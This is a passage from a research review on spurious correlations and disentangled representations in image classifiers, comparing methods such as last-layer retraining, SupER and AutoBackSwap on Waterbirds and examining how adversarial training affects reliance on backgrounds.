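The disentanglement score made no difference to which tests a network passed. When the target was a square on the right, networks with entangled representations tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a similar shape that had appeared there in training. Even when Montero and colleagues gave a network the true features as input, which made its representation perfectly disentangled, it couldn't draw the feature pairs missing from training.

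In a harder task that encouraged the networks to learn separate features, they received two pictures and had to redraw one with a single feature, such as shape, taken from the other. They learned this task with fairly disentangled representations, which scored 0.71 in the test with missing pairs. Even so, the networks' average error was 346 on the missing pairs, compared with 50 on the training pictures.

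Other studies had reported more success. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) notes that they used different datasets and test conditions, and may have succeeded because their tests were easy, with only a few combinations left out. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation unclear, citing a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled networks failed when features interacted.

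In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested how well networks recognise pictures rather than draw them. They trained more than 2,000 networks with 17 methods to identify features such as size, colour and position, including in photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. Every method did worse on unseen combinations and values of these features than on a random selection of test images.

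Among the networks designed for disentanglement, those with higher disentanglement scores did better on the tests. The correlation was 0.63, though it varied between datasets and types of test. Yet these networks did worse overall than ordinary networks trained with labels. Schott and colleagues conclude that designing for disentanglement did not improve performance on new combinations and values.

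Schott and colleagues' correlation of 0.63 is partly circular, because they calculated the disentanglement score on the test images as well as the training images. A network that makes errors on new combinations of features probably also separates the features less cleanly in those images, which lowers its score. When they gave a simple network a representation that separated the features perfectly on the test images, it predicted the features almost without error ($R^2$ of at least 0.99). But this experiment skipped the difficult part, which is turning an unfamiliar image into the right features. Montero and colleagues' perfectly disentangled network had to do the reverse, turning the right features into an unfamiliar image, and it failed.

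The networks mostly made mistakes about the unfamiliar feature. If an object was larger than any in the training set, they tended to underestimate its size, giving a value closer to the training average, but they usually still got its position right. Even ordinary networks showed this limited kind of separation.

The training data can influence disentanglement too. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) varied the number of colours in the training images. With more colours, the representations networks used to identify shape became more disentangled, while those used to identify colour became less so. When models are trained on different datasets, the variety of the images could therefore explain a correlation between disentanglement and generalisation.

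None of these experiments reproduces the main difficulty in Waterbirds, the strong correlation between the bird and the background. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) came closer by correlating pairs of features in the training set. In one case, large objects usually appeared at one end of the range of camera angles and small objects at the other.

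Their theory predicts that this will cause entanglement. The networks they studied treat the numbers in their representation as independent. If one number stood for size and another for angle, a network would treat every combination as common, including large objects at angles where the training set has almost none. It can match the training data exactly only by mixing the two features.

The experimental results supported this. Träuble and colleagues scored how entangled size and angle were in the representation, with higher scores meaning they were harder to separate. The average score was 0.38 when the two features were most strongly correlated and 0.08 when they were uncorrelated. The problem didn't show up in scores that covered all the features at once, so a network can look well disentangled overall while mixing the two features that matter most.

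One of these networks could still redraw combinations of size and angle that never appeared in its training set. The two features varied along diagonal lines in its representation, and the new combinations fell where extending those lines would put them. Träuble and colleagues also separated the features afterwards with a simple correction based on 100 labelled images, which reduced average entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17, but the network had redrawn the new combinations without this correction.

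## Does separation help when backgrounds change?

On Waterbirds, a network trained in the standard way makes many mistakes when the bird and the background don't match. It may not have learned what distinguishes the birds, or it may have learned this but still give the background too much weight. In the second case, reweighting the features it already has may be enough, without learning a new representation that separates the signals.

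### What plain training already learns

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by taking the backgrounds away. They started from ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on several versions of Waterbirds. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

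| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any mismatched birds, and it scored only 38.4% on its worst group. With the backgrounds removed, it scored 94%, about the same as the network trained on balanced backgrounds, so it had learned to tell the birds apart.

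The last row suggests that deleting backgrounds from the training images does not solve the problem. That network was trained on Waterbirds images without backgrounds, yet its accuracy fell by 20 points when the test images included them.

ImageNet contains many birds, so these networks may have learned their bird features in pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on Dominoes, a set of artificial pictures in which the top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is spurious, and the bottom half determines the label. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks' accuracy on their worst group was 0%. But a simple classifier trained on their internal features could still identify the bottom half accurately if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing. The classifier failed when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much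 harder to learn than a 0 or a 1, but worked again when 1% of the training pictures broke the correlation.

A network can have good features and still give wrong answers if its last layer weights them badly. That layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, another is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive total means "waterbird". With weights of 2 and 3, a landbird over water gets −2 + 3 = 1, which is wrong. Changing the second weight to 0 gives −2, which is right, without changing either feature. Real networks behave roughly like this on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for a picture are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

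Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore trains a network in the standard way, discards its last layer and fits a new one on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common. A penalty on the size of the new layer's weights pushes the weights on unneeded features towards zero. For Waterbirds, they took these images from the 1,199-image validation set. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

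Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs in which few of the blond people are men, it raised worst-group accuracy for recognising blond hair from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% there and 88.9% on CelebA. It gives extra weight during training to the groups with the largest errors. It needs a background label for every training image, while last-layer retraining needs such labels only for the validation images.

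These results weaken the case for designs with separate C and S signals, since an ordinary network reached 92.9% without them. But reweighting can't supply features the network lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with their natural textures removed. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of answers based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

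### When features are mixed

A last layer can undo some kinds of mixing. Suppose one neuron stores the sum of the two features in the example above and another stores their difference. Neither neuron describes the bird alone, but giving both a weight of 1 cancels the background and leaves the shape. Deleting one of the neurons wouldn't separate the features, because each neuron carries information about both features.

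Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, ran into this problem with real networks. They froze three pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on their Waterbirds features. To find the neurons that depend on the background, they used the outline of each bird and a standard method for estimating how much each pixel $p$ contributes to neuron $i$, written $a_i(p)$. The score for a neuron is its average contribution from the bird's pixels $B$ minus that from the background's pixels $G$:

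$$s_i = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B}|a_i(p)| \;-\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G}|a_i(p)|,$$

averaged over the training images. Keeping the 100 highest-scoring of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, keeping 100 neurons reduced it from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700 made no difference.

The team then looked for a better set of axes. A linear encoder splits the features $z$ into C, S and a remainder, and a linear decoder rebuilds $z$ from all three. Training minimises

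$$\ell(C,\text{bird}) + \ell(S,\text{background}) + 10\,\|\hat z - z\| + 50\,\text{HSIC}(C,S),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification error, $\hat z$ is the rebuilt version of $z$ and HSIC measures how strongly C and S depend on each other. So that the last term doesn't penalise a correct separation, Darbinyan and colleagues first repeat images from the small groups until all four groups are the same size.

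Classifying from the 20 main directions of variation within C gave the best results. These are the worst-group accuracies, with an upper estimate from classifiers trained on part of the test set, where backgrounds are balanced:

| Network | All features | Selected neurons | Linear separation | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
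| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Deleting neurons is therefore a poor way to remove the background, but a linear combination of neurons can remove most of its influence. This is consistent with last-layer retraining. Because the encoder is linear, a linear classifier on C is also a linear classifier on the original features, so separation adds no information and only leads to better weights. Darbinyan and colleagues don't report a classifier trained directly on the rebalanced images, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from balancing alone.

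Their ResNet-50 figures are also 11 to 15 points below those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained the whole network on Waterbirds before replacing the last layer. Ordinary training on the biased data may itself have made the bird features easier for the last layer to use.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the mixing to global average pooling, a standard step in convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps, small grids that record how strongly a pattern appears at each position in the image. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean. Suppose a map has four cells and responds to both bills and waves. Its mean is 3 whether it has a 4 at the bill and an 8 at the waves or a 12 at the bill alone, with 0 in the remaining cells. The network's last layer therefore receives the same value in both cases.

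To measure the mixing, they swapped one half of a Dominoes picture at a time for the same half of another picture. If $E_C$ is the change in the network's output when the causal half changes, and $E_S$ is the change when the spurious half does, then the causal share is

$$\frac{E_C}{E_C + E_S}.$$

The figure was around 50% for whole feature maps but usually close to 0% or 100% for single positions within a map. The two kinds of feature were separate until pooling combined them.

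Chew and Wang replace the mean with a weighted sum, using weights that a small attention module calculates for each picture. They retrain only this module and the last layer on a small balanced set. The causal share of the network's predictions was 69.9% after plain training, 81.6% after last-layer retraining and 95.2% with the attention module. A network trained without any spurious correlation reached 95.6%.

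Accuracy improved much less. On mismatched Dominoes pictures it rose from 75.6% with last-layer retraining to 79.0%, and on mismatched Waterbirds pictures from 73.3% to 74.6%, below Group DRO's 76.7%. All the Waterbirds figures are low because the networks were small and had no pretraining. In a control experiment on animal photographs, also retraining the last convolutional layer helped less than the attention module despite adding more adjustable parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the module was no better than last-layer retraining.

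### A word for the kind of object

Last-layer retraining needs pictures that break the correlation, and sometimes nobody has any. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use other information instead.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single word to specify the task: the name of a superclass, a broader category that covers all the labels. If every waterbird in the training set is over water and every landbird is over land, the same pictures and labels could belong to a task of classifying birds or one of classifying backgrounds. The superclass "bird" specifies that the task is to classify birds.

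Their method, SupER, separates representations. A variational autoencoder compresses each picture into a list of numbers, which SupER divides into C and S. The word comes in through CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions from the internet that scores how well a text fits a picture. From CLIP's response to "a bird", SupER calculates a map $M$ of the pixels that matter for the match. Two classifiers predict the label, one from C and one from S, and each has a similar map, $A_C$ or $A_S$. Training adds the penalty

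$$\|M - A_C\|^2 + \|(1-M) - A_S\|^2,$$

which pushes C towards the bird and S towards everything else. At test time only the classifier on C is used.

On standard Waterbirds, SupER raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% with plain training to 84.4%, but last-layer retraining reached 89.7%. When the training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds, SupER scored highest at 79.7%, compared with 62.1% for the best competing method, 48.2% for last-layer retraining and 46.4% for plain training.

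Liu and colleagues also trained and tested a network on the birds alone, which scored 85.6%. Several methods score higher than this on ordinary Waterbirds, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the field has overfitted to the benchmark. That is possible, but 85.6% may not be the limit for birds alone, since Kirichenko and colleagues reached 95.5% with birds on grey backgrounds.

Unlike most studies, the one by Liu and colleagues varied the pressure to separate features within a single design. On a set of dog photographs, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as they strengthened the term that makes the autoencoder's numbers independent. It also rose and then fell on another dataset as they increased the weight on CLIP's guidance. Using the word "animal" instead of "dog" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points across six sets of dog pictures.

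### Swapping the backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, change the training data and leave the classifier alone. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. People mark which patches of a coarse grid contain the bird, in 287 Waterbirds pictures. A small network learns from these to find the bird in all the other training pictures.
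2. An image generator fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
3. During training, the method pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after resizing, moving and rotating them.

The method picks a class at random and takes the background from a picture of that class. This works without background labels because class and background are closely linked.

On standard Waterbirds, AutoBackSwap beat last-layer retraining's worst-group accuracy of 90.7% by more than 2 points. When the training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds, AutoBackSwap still reached 92.2%, while last-layer retraining fell to 15.1%, Group DRO to 27.6% and plain training to 33.4%. An older method that also edits the images, but needs an exact outline of every bird, scored 79.1%.

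Last-layer retraining collapsed here because it lacked a set of pictures from which a new last layer could learn to ignore the background. The collapse doesn't show that the network lacked bird features, since Kirichenko and colleagues had found those features even in a network trained without any mismatched birds.

The quality of the pasted pictures hardly mattered. Filling each hole with the picture's average colour instead of a generated background lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Finding the whole bird mattered more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the patch labels left out the bird's edges, presumably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background.

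Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well because the Waterbirds test pictures are birds pasted onto backgrounds, and AutoBackSwap trains the classifier on nearly the same kind of picture. The method also did well, though less consistently, on Spawrious, whose pictures of four dog breeds in six settings are generated without pasting. Across six versions of the Spawrious task, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 92.6%, compared with 34.5% to 89.1% for plain training.

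### Asking a teacher about altered images

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) also changes the training data, but its method doesn't require knowing the spurious feature in advance. An image generator alters a training picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the label has changed.

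In one task, the classifier must recognise smiles, and most smiling faces in the training set carry a copyright tag. If the generator changes the classifier's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" just by adding a tag, the teacher rejects the change. The altered picture joins the training set with its original label, and the classifier trains again. This cycle can repeat several times.

Bender and colleagues report the average accuracy over the four groups, which is less strict than worst-group accuracy:

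| Task | Spurious feature | Plain training | Last-layer retraining | Counterfactuals and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

Each of the first three tasks used 1,000 images. On the cancer task, an earlier method that penalises a classifier for using a known spurious feature did better, with 81.3%.

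Spurious features can also belong to the object being classified. In the follicle task, the spurious feature is the follicle's size, while its stage depends on its layers of cells. Pasting the follicle onto another background at its original size wouldn't remove the correlation between size and stage.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly, so these results show how well the method works with an almost ideal teacher. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but Bender and colleagues tested this only on simple pictures of squares. Random feedback reduced accuracy to chance, so the gain doesn't come just from having more pictures.

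### Separating CLIP's features

*Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* separates representations without any information about the spurious feature. It applies independent component analysis to CLIP's image features to find directions that are statistically independent and far from normally distributed. Two independent factors mixed by a rotation can be recovered if at least one is not normally distributed, so this method can succeed where separation was impossible in the earlier example of bill length and water. It learns the directions from 100,000 unlabelled ImageNet images, then trains a small classifier on a few labelled images per class.

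With 16 images per class, the gains over Tip-Adapter, the closest comparable method, were small:

| Test set | Tip-Adapter | With separated features |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.45% | 66.04% |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 56.85% | 57.32% |
| Drawings (ImageNet-Sketch) | 35.00% | 35.87% |

The improvement is about as large on ordinary ImageNet as on the shifted sets, so there is little sign that the method particularly helps under shift. Leaving out the separation step reduced average accuracy on 11 ordinary datasets from 77.60% to 75.95%, but the paper doesn't repeat this test on the shifted sets. Neither shifted set isolates changes in background, and the method doesn't identify which components describe the object. It also assumes that the true factors are independent, but ducks and ponds, for example, tend to appear together.

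### What each method needs to know

The next table collects the Waterbirds results. The baselines differ because the teams trained their networks differently, so each method is best compared with plain training in its own row. "No mismatches" means every training bird was on its usual background.

| Method | What it changes | Extra information | Training set | Plain training | With the method | Reported by |
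|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Weight of each group in training | Background label for every training image | Standard | 74.9% | 91.4% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Last layer | Background labels for validation images | Standard | 74.9% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Linear separation, ResNet-50 | Representation | Background label for every training image | Standard | 60.2% | 81.7% | Darbinyan and colleagues |
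| SupER | Representation | The word "bird", and CLIP | Standard | 64.9% | 84.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| SupER | Representation | The word "bird", and CLIP | No mismatches | 46.4% | 79.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| AutoBackSwap | Training images | Patch labels for 287 images | Standard | 74.9% | Over 92.7% | Roder and Schweighofer |
| AutoBackSwap | Training images | Patch labels for 287 images | No mismatches | 33.4% | 92.2% | Roder and Schweighofer |

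Separated representations help in all three of their rows, but the methods with the highest scores either leave the representation unchanged or edit the images. SupER's advantage is that it needs only one word and a pretrained network, with no labels for backgrounds or bird outlines.

### Broad comparisons

Developers usually test their own method more carefully than the alternatives. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods, including plain training and IRM, using the same networks and amount of tuning. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each time holding back one environment for testing. Some environments, such as photographs and cartoons, differ in more than background.

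No method beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one point. With settings chosen using held-out images from the training environments, plain training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. On coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. IRM scored higher on these digits, by 70.2% to 58.5%, only when settings were chosen using images from the test environment, which in practice nobody has in advance.

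Average accuracy can hide improvements in small groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy in these groups directly, comparing 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records and training more than 10,000 models. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points on average, but balancing the data used to train the representation made almost no difference. This supports the view that plain training often learns adequate features, though balancing the training data isn't the same as splitting the representation into C and S.

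The gains disappeared when the test set had contexts missing from training. On a dataset based on the ImageNet-9 background test, worst-case accuracy was 76.8% for plain training, 74.4% for last-layer retraining and 78.2% for the best method. NICO++ is a larger successor to NICO, the dataset on which CaaM had gained about four points. On NICO++, plain training scored 35.0% and last-layer retraining 38.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

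How researchers choose among trained models can matter as much as the method. Without background labels, choosing the model with the best overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15 points compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points.

### Do large pretrained models still rely on backgrounds?

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested ImageNet classifiers on web photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. Four models predicted the missing object anyway. A correction called SpuFix reduced these errors with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

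Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with more pretraining data, from the standard ImageNet to a version with about 21,000 classes and then to a still larger collection. Darbinyan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since a linear classifier scored 60.2% on ResNet-50's features and 88.5% on DINOv2's. Separation added 21.5 points for ResNet-50 but only 5.5 for DINOv2, which had less room to improve.

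Roder and Schweighofer tested three large models without any training on the task: CLIP, the segmentation model SAM 3, and Qwen3-VL, a language model that can also interpret images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for SAM 3 and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL. It's hard to tell whether the two low scores reflect heavy reliance on backgrounds, because CLIP and SAM 3 may simply be bad at telling landbirds from waterbirds. CLIP was right on only 60.0% of all test images and SAM 3 on 64.1%, whereas always answering "landbird" would score 78%.

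Qwen3-VL provides more direct evidence. Its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, and it performed significantly worse without that instruction. The birds and backgrounds were the same both times, so the background must have been influencing its answers.

On Spawrious, the large models did much better. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, and on the hardest version it beat AutoBackSwap by 79.9% to 64.3%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because dogs are common in the data these models learned from and dog breeds have no strong link to particular backgrounds. Corgis and labradors are about equally likely to appear on a beach, but ducks are usually near water. A model trained on the whole internet will therefore have learned to associate ducks with water, and more pictures of the same kind won't remove that association.

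Specialised models have similar problems. Bender and colleagues tested UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, on the cancer task in which the hospital was the spurious feature. A linear classifier on UNI's features had an average group accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 55.3% for a small network trained from scratch. Correcting the classifiers with counterfactuals and a teacher raised accuracy to 75.2% for the UNI classifier and 78.7% for the small network.

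## Does training against attacks increase reliance on spurious features?

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on backgrounds, especially when the training attacks are limited in l2 norm. A network can therefore become more robust to attacks but less robust to context shift. CaaM, by contrast, improved accuracy in new contexts but failed almost completely under attack.

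The evidence is weaker for l-infinity attacks, and a theoretical analysis from January 2026 describes conditions in which they reduce reliance on spurious features.

### Why a spurious feature can help against an attacker

Moayeri and colleagues start with a linear model and unlimited data. The features $X$ follow a normal distribution, and the number to predict, $Y$, is a weighted sum of the causal features plus some noise. The model predicts $Y$ with weights $\theta$, and an attacker may change $X$ by up to $\epsilon$ under the lp norm. Their Theorem 1 gives the average squared error under the worst permitted attack:

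$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error on unaltered data, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$. The term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest the attacker can push the prediction, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. What $\|\theta\|_q$ measures depends on the attack:

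- An l1 attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so the damage depends on that weight alone.
- An l2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the damage depends on the square root of the sum of squared weights.
- An l-infinity attacker changes every feature by $\epsilon$, and the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

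Suppose there is one causal feature, with a correct weight of 1, and one spurious feature that copies it exactly. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then give identical predictions on unaltered data. If the spurious feature is three times larger than the causal one, the weights (0, ⅓) also give the same predictions. This is the damage for each unit of $\epsilon$:

| Weights (causal, spurious) | l1 attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
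|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½, exact copy | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓, copy three times larger | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sharing the weight between two features halves the damage from an l1 attack and reduces the damage from an l2 attack. It makes no difference to an l-infinity attack, which can change both features by the full $\epsilon$. A larger spurious feature helps even against l-infinity attacks, because a change of $\epsilon$ is small compared with it.

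Real spurious features aren't exact copies, so using them adds some error. Suppose the two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the noise in $Y$ has variance 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The theorem then gives these squared errors:

| Weights (causal, spurious) | No attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
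| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Moving a fifth of the weight to the spurious feature nearly doubles error on unaltered data but lowers error under an l2 attack. Under an l-infinity attack, the purely causal model has the lowest error of the three.

Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss numerically for a model with two causal and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the total squared weight. This share rose with $\epsilon$ under l1 and l2 attacks. Under l-infinity attacks, the model did not use the spurious features unless they were larger than the causal ones. With strong l1 attacks, the share levelled off at the fraction of features that are spurious, because equal weights then give a lower loss than unequal ones. With 4 causal and 16 spurious features, it would reach 80%.

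When random noise disrupted the spurious correlations, an adversarially trained model that could use all the features was consistently affected more than one restricted to the causal features.

The theorem gives only the loss, so the evidence that reliance rises comes from these small examples. The model assumes that causal and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for a bird and a pond but not for a tint over the whole image. Plain training with unlimited data finds the correct weights in this model, so it never uses the spurious features. Adversarial training can therefore only leave reliance at zero or increase it, whereas real networks already rely on backgrounds before adversarial training.

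### Tests on twenty networks

To test real networks, Moayeri and colleagues used twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that the team behind *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) had released. Half were ResNet-18s and half ResNet-50s. For each architecture there were five l2 limits, from 0.25 to 5, and five l-infinity limits, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table compares them with plainly trained networks of the same architecture:

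| Test | Sign of greater reliance on the background | l2 networks | l-infinity networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Larger background gap | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger gap between matched and mismatched backgrounds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10, ten broad classes | Less sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background | Yes, increasingly with the limit | Yes |
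| Salient ImageNet-1M, 1,000 classes | The same, for causal and spurious regions | Yes, increasingly with the limit | No consistent effect |

The l2 results are consistent, but five or six networks out of ten is close to an even split. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds also grew fairly steadily with the attack limit, so they are less likely to be due to chance variation between training runs.

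The ResNet-50 trained with the largest l2 limit lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the plain ResNet-50. These are relative drops, because the adversarially trained network was much less accurate on ImageNet, at 56.13% compared with 75.80%.

On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new last layer on the usual biased training set. Kirichenko and colleagues had shown that a last layer can give the background too much weight even when the network has learned good features for the birds. The larger gaps therefore don't prove that adversarial training damaged the bird features. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups would help settle whether it did.

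Moayeri and colleagues suggest that l-infinity training had no consistent effect on Salient ImageNet-1M because spurious features are effectively smaller when there are 1,000 classes. With ten broad classes, an attacker might have to turn a road into an ocean, but with 1,000, a slight change in the background may be enough to suggest a different label. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports this idea only slightly. They trained plain networks on the same images with finer or coarser classes, and the background gap was just 2.3% smaller with the finest classes, at 13.3%.

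Tests on 21 more networks mostly gave the same results. A wider ResNet-50 trained with an l2 limit of 5 had an absolute background gap 50% larger than its plain counterpart's. But some wide networks trained on l-infinity attacks had smaller gaps than the plain network, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this.

### Results from other datasets

*Spurious Features Everywhere* also tested adversarially trained networks on its photographs of spurious features without their objects. For the hummingbird class, the score is the probability that a network assigns higher "hummingbird" confidence to a photograph of a hummingbird than to one of only a bird feeder. Averaged over 100 such classes, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 0.630 and 0.651, compared with 0.851 for a plain ResNet-50. The lowest score for any plain network trained on standard ImageNet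 was 0.748.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers built the test. They used the network that scored 0.630 to find the spurious features and rank the photographs, so the test may over-represent photographs that this network misclassifies. The networks also differed in ImageNet accuracy (81.2% for the plain ResNet-50 and below 58% for the two robust networks), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

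On NICO, the effect is in the same direction but small. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy fell from 72.1% with plain training to 70.5% with adversarial training. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a drop from 70.7% to 68.2%, and a much larger one when the training attacks were stronger. The 1.6- and 2.5-point drops are close to the variation between runs. On PACS, where the images change from photographs to cartoons or sketches, Xin and colleagues found a slight gain from adversarial training, from 81.5% to 82.0%.

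Adversarially trained features can also be useful for new tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* found that robust networks, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy, matched or beat plain ones across 12 other classification tasks. Those networks could adapt to the new data using labelled images, whereas a network under context shift has to use what it learned from the old correlations.

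Research on backdoors has found a similar trade-off. A backdoor is a spurious feature that an attacker plants in the training data, such as a small sticker that always appears with one label. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), several studies have observed that networks hardened against certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

### Is the cost limited to broken correlations?

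Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training harms robustness to changed data only when the change breaks spurious correlations. They compared accuracy on ObjectNet with accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. These corruptions affect object and background alike, so they preserve correlations such as ducks appearing on ponds. All the networks kept roughly the same share of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones kept a smaller share than the others on ObjectNet.

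Other measurements contradict the word "only". Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, controlled for ordinary accuracy by using only images that both the plain and the robust network classified correctly before corruption. Their robust networks were trained on l2 attacks. These are the accuracies after corruption:

| Architecture | Plain training | Adversarial training |
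|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.06% | 44.94% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.27% | 38.76% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.92% | 48.80% |

Adversarial training helped AlexNet but hurt the two more accurate architectures, even though no background had changed.

In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) found an even larger drop in accuracy on low-contrast images. A plain ResNet-50 classified 83.6% of them correctly, compared with 32.1% for a version trained against l2 attacks and 29.3% for one trained against l-infinity attacks. Their networks have the same ImageNet accuracies as those Moayeri and colleagues tested, so they are probably the same networks.

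Adversarial training therefore has drawbacks unrelated to spurious correlations. Some of the extra loss on ObjectNet may come from these drawbacks, since ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects. ImageNet-9 is better evidence about backgrounds because its two versions differ only in the background.

### Less texture, more background

Adversarial training also makes networks rely less on texture. Chen and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, an average of 25% matched the shape for standard networks and 67% for adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks also had generally smoother first-layer filters, which in AlexNet blocked pixel-sized noise.

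Gavrikov and colleagues found that l-infinity training had about the same effect as l2 training. A ResNet-50 gave the shape's label for 17.4% of all the conflicting pictures after plain training, 44.0% after l2 training and 43.1% after l-infinity training.

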